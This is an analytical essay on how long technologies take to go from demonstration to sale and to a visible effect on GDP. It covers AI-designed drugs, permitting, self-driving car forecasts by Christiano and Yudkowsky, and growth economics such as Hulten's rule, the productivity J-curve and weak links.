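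The 340 days are also the lag for a new product made with an existing technology. The vaccine carries genetic instructions in messenger RNA, and Moderna had been testing vaccines of this type in people since 2015. Earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine copies. Some rivals failed despite the same urgency. Merck gave up on both of its candidates in January 2021, and CureVac's messenger RNA vaccine was only 48 per cent effective.

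### Drugs designed with AI

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two Phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients, about 70 per cent had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 per cent on placebo and about 30 per cent on apremilast, an older pill. Chu reports in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that the drug has also beaten Sotyktu, an approved rival of the same type. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

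These are strong results, but it isn't clear how much credit AI should get. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". The later stages also did not go unusually fast. According to BioPharma Dive, Nimbus had already declared success in Phase 2 when it sold the drug to Takeda in December 2022, so any market launch will come more than four years after that success.

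Rentosertib is a better test because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a candidate ready for preclinical development. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives four to five years as the typical time for this work and 2021 as the start of Phase 1 trials.

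Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the high-dose group had only 18 patients. Insilico Medicine gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose in September 2026 and plans to treat 320 people for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 "under favorable conditions", which means late 2029 or 2030.

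AI therefore saved perhaps two and a half to three and a half years in discovery, if the company's account and the comparison are fair. Trials and review will take eight or nine years. Discovery, trials and review together will take about ten years instead of about thirteen, so cutting discovery time by two thirds shortens the total by roughly a quarter. Rentosertib could still be on sale by 2032, but a drug designed by AI in 2027 that spends eight years in trials could not be on sale before 2035.

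On a looser definition that counts AI-assisted drugs, China has conditionally approved one, Mprosevir, for mild to moderate Covid-19. Chemists tagged each of 49 billion compounds with DNA so they could test them together, and found more than 100 promising molecules. AI narrowed these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that only three and a half years passed between the discovery of the candidate and the end of its trials. The disease probably explains much of that speed, because most patients with mild Covid-19 recover within a couple of weeks, so a trial can measure the result quickly. Mprosevir is also the first approved small-molecule drug from a DNA-tagged library, 34 years after the idea first appeared.

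AI-discovered drugs have so far succeeded much more often in Phase 1 trials than in Phase 2. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a count by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase 1 but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2, about the normal rate for that phase. IQVIA (2026) found a Phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent for AI-enabled programmes at small companies over the latest three years. One explanation, in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, which AI can improve, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on biology that AI does not yet predict well.

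The Phase 1 advantage may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The Phase 2 sample is too small to settle much, since 4 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 12 and 74 per cent. If AI raised Phase 1 success to 87.5 per cent and changed nothing else, the industry estimate of the chance of approval would rise from 9.6 to 13.3 per cent, so more drugs would reach patients, but none would arrive sooner.

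There have been clear failures too. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work.

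### Power plants and software

Getting permission for a solar farm usually takes longer than building it. The equipment is already on the market, and a crew can often install it within about a year. But the developer may need land-use and environmental permits, and must ask the grid operator for a connection. The operator studies whether the new plant would overload existing lines and who should pay to strengthen them. If one project in the queue withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it.

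Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks grid connection queues in the United States, found that the typical project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from connection request to operation, compared with less than two years in 2008. That time includes construction and any financing delays, so approval does not account for all of it. Only about a fifth of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. Power lines can take even longer. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and began construction in 2023.

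None of this would stop a new kind of solar panel from going on sale, because the first buyer needs only one site with a permit, though widespread use needs thousands. For a new reactor, the regulator must also approve the design. NuScale, an American company, applied for certification of its small reactor at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The review alone took six years, far longer than the FDA takes to review a drug. NuScale's first planned American project collapsed later in 2023.

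Most software needs no approval before release. OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent the months between testing and improving the model, but no law required it to wait for a regulator. Regulators can still intervene after release. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Software does need approval when it takes on a regulated job, such as diagnosing disease or driving a car, and it may need permits in each place it operates. The share of the economy regulated in this way also affects growth. Some critics expect regulation to block most growth from AI, though the researcher Carl Shulman disagrees.

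### Whether the evidence could come faster

Regulators have sometimes moved quickly without a pandemic. In February 1985 scientists found that AZT, a compound first made in the 1960s as a possible cancer drug, stopped HIV from multiplying in the laboratory. The first patient took it that July, and the FDA approved it in March 1987. The main trial ended early because 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT. Patients had no other treatment, and the benefit was so large that it showed within months.

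The size of the benefit matters because it determines how many patients a trial needs. When a trial compares two averages, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where n is the number of patients in each group, σ measures how much patients vary, and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If δ doubles, the trial needs only a quarter as many patients, and enrolment can finish much sooner. So if AI finds much better drugs, and not merely more of them, it will shorten trials without any change in the rules.

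AI could also help choose patients who are likely to respond. Wong and colleagues found that programmes using biological markers to select patients had a 10.3 per cent chance of approval, against 5.5 per cent for the others. But most of those programmes were for cancer, and the difference disappeared when the analysis included trials still testing whether a marker was useful.

Paperwork, recruitment and the gaps between trials are easier to shorten than the treatment itself. Rentosertib's last stage should take three to four years, of which each patient spends one on treatment. Even if everything else took no time, that year would remain. Shortening it would require a measurement at, say, three months that reliably predicts the result at twelve. AI might find one, but regulators would want proof that it predicts what happens to patients, and the first proof would have to come from trials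 long enough to observe those outcomes.

A typical programme that finished in 2025 entered human testing around 2015, before drug companies had any of the current AI tools, so IQVIA's ten-year median is not evidence that AI has failed to speed up trials.

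## Self-driving cars: a forecast followed to the present

Self-driving cars have gone from demonstration to regular sale, and their adoption is just beginning. Along the way, many people forecast dates for these stages, including some who disagreed about how much warning the world would get of transformative AI. We can therefore check both how long each stage took and how accurate the forecasts were.

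### From the desert to ten cities

The table starts with three races for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held between 2004 and 2007. Google's driverless car project began in 2009 and became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | In DARPA's first race, across the Mojave Desert, no vehicle gets further than 7.4 miles |
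| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
| November 2007 | Six vehicles finish a course with traffic on a closed air base |
| January 2009 | Google starts its project |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public streets in Austin |
| December 2018 | Waymo starts charging selected passengers near Phoenix, with employees at the wheel |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a paid service with no driver to the public near Phoenix |
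| June 2024 | Waymo opens to everyone in San Francisco |
| November 2024 | Los Angeles follows |
| March and June 2025 | Waymo starts in Austin and then Atlanta, through Uber's app |
| January 2026 | Waymo starts in Miami |
| February 2026 | Waymo starts in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, by invitation at first |

October 2020 is the best date for commercialisation, because the paying passengers in 2018 were part of a trial and usually had a Waymo employee in the driving seat. The date of demonstration is harder to choose. The lag is 15 years if counted from the 2005 desert race, 13 from the 2007 traffic course and five from the 2015 ride in Austin. The 2007 course seems the fairest choice, because a self-driving car has to cope with other traffic.

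A lag of 13 years is quite ordinary, as the median for the consumer devices that Gross and colleagues studied was 12 years. It seemed long because companies had promised a much shorter one. Zipper reports in *Companies are racing to make self-driving cars. But why?* that Ford planned in 2016 to offer self-driving taxis by 2021, and that Lyft claimed it would start even sooner. Argo AI, which Ford was relying on for the technology, closed in 2022.

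### How much driving they do

In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week. It gave about 15 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024. Judging by a December 2025 software recall of 3,067 cars, its fleet was about 3,000, or roughly one in every 90,000 vehicles on American roads.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the closest rival. Its Apollo Go service provided as many as 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025 and was present in 22 cities, most of them in China. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had between 1,000 and 1,200 vehicles by January 2026.

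Waymo's American rivals were much smaller. Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and started removing the employee from some cars in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025.

Waymo's rides are a tiny share of American driving. If each ride takes ten miles, including the empty trip to the pick-up, 400,000 rides a week come to about 210 million miles a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about 0.006 per cent.

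To account for a tenth of all miles driven in America, the service would have to grow about 1,600-fold, to nearly five million cars at the same mileage per car. That would take until late 2032 if rides tripled every year, as they did in 2025, or until 2036 if they doubled. Even doubling may be optimistic, because somebody has to build the cars and a depot for them in every city, and a small company can triple its output far more easily than one that already runs a million cars.

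### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen such bets. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 per cent. By 2018 his estimate was below 50 per cent, and he conceded in July 2023, when only Phoenix clearly met the standard.

Christiano's reasons for betting were fairly general. Seven years is a long time, and he thought people were too confident that the limitations of 2016 would last. But he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. Most people he spoke to thought that even 50 per cent was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. These insiders were much more cautious than Ford and Lyft had been in their announcements. Christiano concluded that experts often know about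 obstacles they can't easily explain to an outsider.

Looking back, he thought that the evidence available in 2016 justified a probability of 30 to 40 per cent, and that 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. A single outcome gives him little reason to change his mind much. Someone who said 60 per cent gave a 40 per cent chance to what happened, while a sceptic who said 10 per cent gave it a 90 per cent chance. The outcome favours the sceptic by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand would now think it about 69 per cent likely that the sceptic had the better forecast. The number of bets doesn't change this, because they all depended on nearly the same event.

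In July 2023 Christiano made a new forecast, with a median of about January 2026 for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo's launches in February 2026 brought it to ten metropolitan areas. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo had extended its San Francisco service there. Las Vegas would also count, since the forecast did not exclude free rides. Christiano's median was therefore about a month early. A strict judge could choose a later date, because Waymo admitted passengers in the newest cities by invitation, and people had already argued in 2023 about whether a service with a waiting list was open to the public.

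Some of his original bets also required the service to cover more than half the commutes in each city. With that condition, his new median was three and a half years, or about January 2027.

In April 2016 he expected the ten cities within seven years and three months, but they took nearly ten years. An error of that size is normal for technology forecasts, but he lost every bet because the bets had a fixed deadline.

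### Yudkowsky's two predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky used self-driving cars to illustrate his view that AI could end the world before it had much effect on the economy. In a September 2021 exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he imagined that the company whose AI ends the world could also use the technology to build "a true self-driving car". In his scenario, the world ends before regulators approve the car for sale, which would normally take a few years.

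Christiano answered that self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use already, so the important question was whether the company could put its improvements into those cars. Yudkowsky attributed their disagreement to a general difference in their timelines. They may have disagreed more about AI than about cars. When Christiano asked what the world might look like in ten years if there were still no AGI, Yudkowsky's list included self-driving cars, because ten years is enough time for many countries to approve them.

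The better-known prediction is more extreme. In late 2021, a reader commenting on the debate quoted Yudkowsky as guessing, a few days earlier, "AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". The reader introduced the quotation with "[would very tentatively guess that]", so the hedge may be a paraphrase. In Astral Codex Ten's later version, the average person cannot yet buy a self-driving car. That version is more likely to come true, because a company can sell rides for many years before it sells cars.

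If "commercialized" means regular sale to paying customers, Yudkowsky's guess was already wrong when he made it, because Waymo had been selling driverless rides for a year. He presumably meant something more demanding. At the time, he also wrote of "AI freedom-of-the-road", which he expected to arrive later than a billion-dollar market for romantic chatbots, and he thought the existing technology could already earn $10 billion a year if people built new cities around it. So he was probably thinking of a car that can go wherever a human driver can. Waymo's cars stay inside areas the company has mapped, and they get advice from remote staff in situations the software can't resolve.

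### How the verdict depends on the threshold

The next table compares the main forecasts with three thresholds. Some forecasters did not choose these thresholds, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the forecast would fail if read as a prediction about that threshold.

| Forecast | Paid service in one city (met October 2020) | Ten US cities (met February 2026) | A tenth of US miles (not met) |
|---|---|---|---|
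| Ford, 2016: self-driving taxis by 2021 | Right about the industry, wrong about Ford | Wrong | Wrong |
| Christiano, 2016: 60% by July 2023 | Would have won | Lost by 31 months | Would have lost |
| Christiano, 2021: wide use before world-ending AI | Right | Right | Undecided |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: approval only after the world has ended | Wrong | Wrong | Undecided |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: AGI kills everyone before commercialisation | Wrong when made | Wrong | Undecided |
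| Christiano, 2023: median of January 2026 | Already met | Right within about a month | Too early |

The optimists of 2016 look accurate at the lowest threshold, and Yudkowsky looks careless. At the highest threshold, the optimists were wrong by many years and both of Yudkowsky's predictions could still come true. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2032 should even take his predictions seriously at that threshold, because self-driving cars would have to keep tripling their mileage every year to reach a tenth of American driving by then.

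His phrase "approved for sale" suggests another threshold, at which a private buyer can own a car that drives itself unsupervised wherever the owner wants to go. As of early 2026, nobody could buy such a car. Tesla's driver-assistance system came closest, but the company still required the owner to supervise it.

### What took so long

The main obstacle was reliability in rare situations. A car that makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration nine times out of ten. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles, so this car would have to become about 5,000 times more reliable to match them. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls the process a march of nines, in which going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes about as much work as going from 90 to 99. If each factor of ten takes two years,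 the car would need more than seven years after an impressive demonstration to match American drivers.

In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2021), traced his excessive optimism to the successful desert trials. Those trials showed that a computer could follow a track for 132 miles, but a desert has no cyclists, roadworks or police officers waving cars through a red light.

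Waymo was still finding such gaps after years of service. Its December 2025 recall followed reports that its cars had driven past stopped school buses. That month, a power cut also turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. So many cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once that some stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service.

Reliability also takes a long time to prove. Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile and a self-driving fleet covers n miles without causing any. If the fleet were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of this would be e^(−rn), which falls below 5 per cent when n reaches about 3/r. The American rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without causing a death. Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. Injuries are much more common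 than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be shown over fewer miles. Waymo reports about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same mileage. That is the company's own analysis, and the cars had remote help and drove on roads that Waymo selected.

Permits mattered in some places, but Yudkowsky's example exaggerates their role, at least in the United States. Manufacturers there certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. Federal regulators don't approve new cars before sale, but can order a recall afterwards. States decide whether a car may drive itself. Arizona imposed very few conditions, and Waymo was testing cars there with nobody at the wheel in 2017, yet Waymo took three more years to open the service to the public. Permits did delay Waymo in California, which did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout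 San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. New York has continued to require a human driver in the car.

Two accidents removed competitors. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber stopped its tests for months and gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a self-driving car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and California suspended the company's permits. Cruise had been operating or preparing to start in several of the cities that count towards Christiano's bets, so without this accident the count might well have reached ten sooner.

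General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's taxi service because of the cost. By then, in December 2024, it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. A robotaxi company pays for sensors, maps, depots and remote staff years before fares cover them, so only a few very rich owners can afford to wait. Vehicles are getting cheaper, though, and Baidu says its latest model costs less than $30,000.

The pandemic probably mattered least. Waymo suspended passenger service near Phoenix from March to October 2020. Christiano thought the damage to ride-hailing as a whole had been a major setback, but even a one-year delay would explain less than half of his forecast's 31-month error.

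### How far one case generalises

Some people treat self-driving as a preview of AI in general. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses it as a reality check on AGI. He reports that Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's project, expects driverless cars to join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years", and argues that we should believe someone with Urmson's experience when he says the problem is hard. In a blog post, Karpathy recommends the field as an early case study of how society will respond to automation, because driving is a large part of the economy, employs many people and takes place in public.

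Karpathy's use of the case seems safer than Brooks's, which works only if driving is easier than the other things AGI would have to do. That isn't obvious. Christiano points out that evolution has made people very good at perceiving and reacting quickly to the world, so driving could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, even though most adults can learn it in a few months. He also notes that driving depends unusually heavily on reliability. Most minutes of driving are easy, but a driver has to avoid disaster in the rare difficult ones. A programmer, by contrast, can test code before anyone uses it and undo a mistake afterwards.

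Cars also have technical handicaps that other AI systems don't share. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, with a perfect record of who won. A car company has to collect much of its data by sending vehicles out, and it can't cause thousands of collisions to learn from them. The software must also run on a computer inside the car, which limits how far engineers can improve it by making the model larger, as they have done so successfully with language models.

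Christiano changed his mind only a little. He thinks that throughout machine learning the gap between "pretty good" and "good enough to use" is larger than outsiders expect, and that sceptical forecasts deserve more weight than he used to give them. But in 2023 he still gave transformative AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by July 2033. One reason was that the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30 per cent was too low, whereas people who worked on self-driving cars had thought his forecast for them was too optimistic.

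In the 2021 exchange, the two men also argued about Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Christiano thought it was not yet useful. GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, in June 2021 and began selling subscriptions in June 2022. That is a lag of one year, compared with 13 for the self-driving car. A household robot has more in common with the car than with Copilot, because its mistakes can break things or hurt someone.

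## From widespread use to a visible change in GDP

A technology can reach nearly everyone who could use it and still leave GDP close to its old trend. Suppose self-driving vehicles replaced all of the roughly three million truck and delivery drivers in the United States. If each driver costs an employer $60,000 a year, the saving would be $180 billion a year, before paying for the new equipment. That is 0.6 per cent of American GDP, which is about $30 trillion. If the replacement took 15 years, annual growth would rise by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

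### How much one technology can add

Economists usually estimate such effects with a rule that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper,

gain in total output ≈ the activity's share of GDP × the cost saving.

If an activity worth 2 per cent of GDP becomes 30 per cent cheaper, output ends up about 0.6 per cent higher. The economy can still produce everything it produced before, and it has workers and machines worth 0.6 per cent of GDP left over for other things.

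Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, writes the general version, for an economy with many industries, as

dTFP/TFP ≈ Σ δᵢ × dAᵢ/Aᵢ,

where TFP is total factor productivity, Aᵢ is the productivity of industry i, and the weight δᵢ is that industry's sales divided by GDP. The weight depends on sales, and not only on the value the industry itself adds, because a more efficient flour mill saves wheat as well as the miller's time.

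The rule covers only the immediate gain. Firms may respond by investing more, and in the textbook growth model, where a third of income goes to capital, this eventually raises the gain from 0.6 to a still small 0.9 per cent.

The effect on annual growth also depends on how fast people adopt the technology. Suppose adoption follows the logistic curve and takes T years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. The constant k is then 2 ln 9 / T. Adoption is fastest at the halfway point, where a share k/4 of all potential users, or about 1.1/T, switch each year. If the full saving is worth S per cent of GDP, then

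peak addition to annual growth ≈ 1.1 × S / T.

With S at 0.6 and T at 15, the peak is 0.044 percentage points.

| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Peak effect of a saving worth 0.6% of GDP | Saving needed to add one point at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.022 points a year | 27% of GDP |
| 15 | 0.044 points a year | 14% of GDP |
| 3 | 0.22 points a year | 2.7% of GDP |

American manufacturing produces about 10 per cent of GDP. A technology that eliminated that entire cost but took 15 years to spread would add less than a percentage point to growth, even in its best year. If it spread in three years, it could add a full point by saving just 2.7 per cent of GDP. A saving of that size is much easier to imagine, but three years is very fast. Even the quickest of the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied took five years to go from first sale to a fifth of its peak use.

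A single saving can't produce the growth rates that Cotra associates with transformative AI. Raising growth from 2.5 to 20 per cent over 15 years of adoption would require a saving worth 239 per cent of GDP, which is impossible because nobody can save more than the whole cost of an activity. With three years of adoption, it would require a saving worth 48 per cent of GDP. Growth that fast would have to come from many technologies at once, or from one that keeps improving long after people have adopted it.

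### Steam, electricity and computers

Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies. Most of the economy can use such technologies, but only after complementary inventions and a lot of reorganisation. These three are among the technologies most likely to have visibly changed GDP.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), Crafts estimated how much stationary steam engines and railways added to growth in British output per worker. He compared the results with Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates for computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States.

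| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 points a year |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and telecommunications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Part of this calculation applies Hulten's rule. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by 9.66 million horsepower gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year. Crafts then added the effect of equipping each worker with more steam power, and did the same for railways.

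Steam contributed almost nothing to economic growth for 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts puts the lag before its main effect at about 80 years. In the version he published in 2004, he puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

Costs partly explain the delay. Watt's engine did the same work as its predecessors with less than half the coal, but water power was still cheaper in many places. In 1830 British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower in total, the same as water wheels, and made up only about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. A textile mill paid as much for a horsepower of steam in 1830 as in 1800. The price fell quickly only after engineers learned to build boilers that could withstand high pressure, which again cut coal consumption by more than half. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used nearly half of all steam power.

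These estimates leave out steamships and most indirect effects, so they are probably too low. Crafts thinks the indirect effects were negligible before 1850 and perhaps important afterwards, when better engines helped factories cluster in cities. Including them would therefore increase steam's estimated contribution without moving it earlier.

Electricity took about half as long. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, and the main boost to American productivity came in the 1920s. At first, a typical factory owner replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, house them in single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the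 rest. But that usually meant building a new factory, which owners were slow to do while their old ones still made money.

The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in 1990, when he compared the electric motor with the computer. He estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes David calling the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", and adds that it was not complete until the 1940s.

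David was responding to Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Solow was right about overall growth, since American output per hour grew by only 1.36 per cent a year between 1974 and 1990, slow by post-war standards. But computers and telecommunications contributed half of that growth, 0.68 points, so their effect was already in the statistics, while other sources of growth had weakened.

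Overall labour productivity growth then rose too, from 1.54 per cent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 per cent in 1996–2001, an increase of 0.89 points. The contribution of computers and telecommunications rose by 0.92 points, enough to account for the whole increase. This acceleration came 25 years after the first commercial microprocessor, or 45 years after the first commercial computers. From about 2005, productivity growth was again near 1.5 per cent a year.

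Computers were quick by these standards. Crafts argues in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from them sooner. The comparison slightly overstates computers' contribution, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality more generously than is possible for steam engines. Crafts's figures suggest that this adjustment adds nearly 0.2 percentage points to the estimated contribution for 1974–90. Without it, computers would still have contributed about 0.5 points, more than steam ever did.

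A technology can contribute to growth without raising it above trend. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth per person has stayed at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. If so, the next general-purpose technology has to replace the fading contribution of the last one before it can raise growth above trend.

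### The productivity J-curve

Installing a new technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million worth of goods a year. The firm moves five of them off production for two years to redesign the work around a new computer system. Annual sales fall to $9.5 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. The new procedures are valuable, but national accounts leave them out because nobody sells them and statisticians don't treat them as an investment.

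When the redesign is finished, the 100 workers produce $11 million. Productivity appears to jump by 16 per cent, but it is only 10 per cent above where it started, and part of that gain is the return on two years of uncounted work. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model this process in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are increasing their hidden investment, and overstate it later, when firms benefit from that investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would put American TFP 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap opened over 40 years, official growth was too low by nearly 0.4 points a year, as much as steam contributed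 at its peak.

Statisticians have closed part of the gap. The United States began counting business software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, but most training and reorganisation still count as running costs.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. A firm that wastes two years on a useless system shows the same initial dip as one that is about to become much more productive. Stock prices may help tell them apart, since investors may value a firm well above its buildings and machines if they think it has built something its accounts don't show. But investors can be wrong, especially during a boom.

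### Why slow sectors hold back the total

Hulten's rule is accurate for small changes. For large ones, the activity's share of spending shifts as the activity improves, and that shift usually matters more than the size of the improvement.

In the 1960s William Baumol observed that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the composer was alive. Workers elsewhere produce more every decade, so their wages rise. Musicians' wages must rise too, or they will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Spending and employment gradually shift towards the activities where productivity grows least.

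Suppose 100 workers produce either goods or care, one worker makes one unit of either, and people always want equal amounts of both. Fifty workers make goods and fifty provide care, so the economy produces 50 units of each. If goods production becomes ten times more efficient, about nine workers can make the goods while the other 91 provide care, and output rises by 82 per cent to about 91 units of each. A further tenfold improvement adds only 9 per cent, because only nine workers were still making goods. A third adds less than 1 per cent. Output can never exceed 100 units of each, however efficient goods production becomes.

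In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi extended Hulten's rule to large changes. They found that the effect of such changes depends on how easily buyers can replace one product with another, how industries supply each other, whether production gets cheaper at larger scale, and how freely workers and capital can move. They estimate that the shift of spending towards industries with slow productivity growth reduced American TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year. In their summary for EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, they also report that in a model of the business cycle these effects amplify bad shocks and weaken good ones. For example, losing all electricity would reduce a country's GDP by far more than electricity's share of it, while unlimited free electricity would raise GDP by much less than one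 might hope.

Charles Jones calls the slow activities weak links, an idea that comes from Michael Kremer's O-ring theory. The theory is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In most production, doing one task very well can't make up for failing at another. Jones's favourite example is the computer. People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity hasn't risen nearly as much. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

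Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a growth model. Total output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If tasks that earn a share s of income become unlimited and free, while the inputs to all other tasks stay the same, their formula implies that output is multiplied by

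(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore produce a one-time rise in GDP of about 2 per cent.

For larger shares, the result depends heavily on σ. According to Conversable Economist, in one of Jones's illustrative calculations AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent. The formula above gives that figure if σ is 0.2, but if σ is 0.5, GDP doubles. Economists have estimated how easily machines replace workers today, but nobody has observed an economy in which machines do all the cognitive labour, so neither result is very reliable.

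The formula also assumes that displaced workers produce nothing in other jobs. In the example of goods and care, the whole gain came from workers who moved to care. If half of all workers became available for nursing, building and repairs, and could learn those jobs, output could rise by much more than the formula implies.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its TFP growth up to 2023. So the growth came mainly from automating more tasks. The exact figure is doubtful, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks firms automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

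In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links make growth accelerate slowly at first, but growth explodes if machines take over the last tasks that people do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come sooner, and therefore predicts far faster growth. Their dispute is about how soon machines will be able to do everything. If a few important tasks still need people, both sides should expect GDP to understate how much AI can do.

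### Faster research

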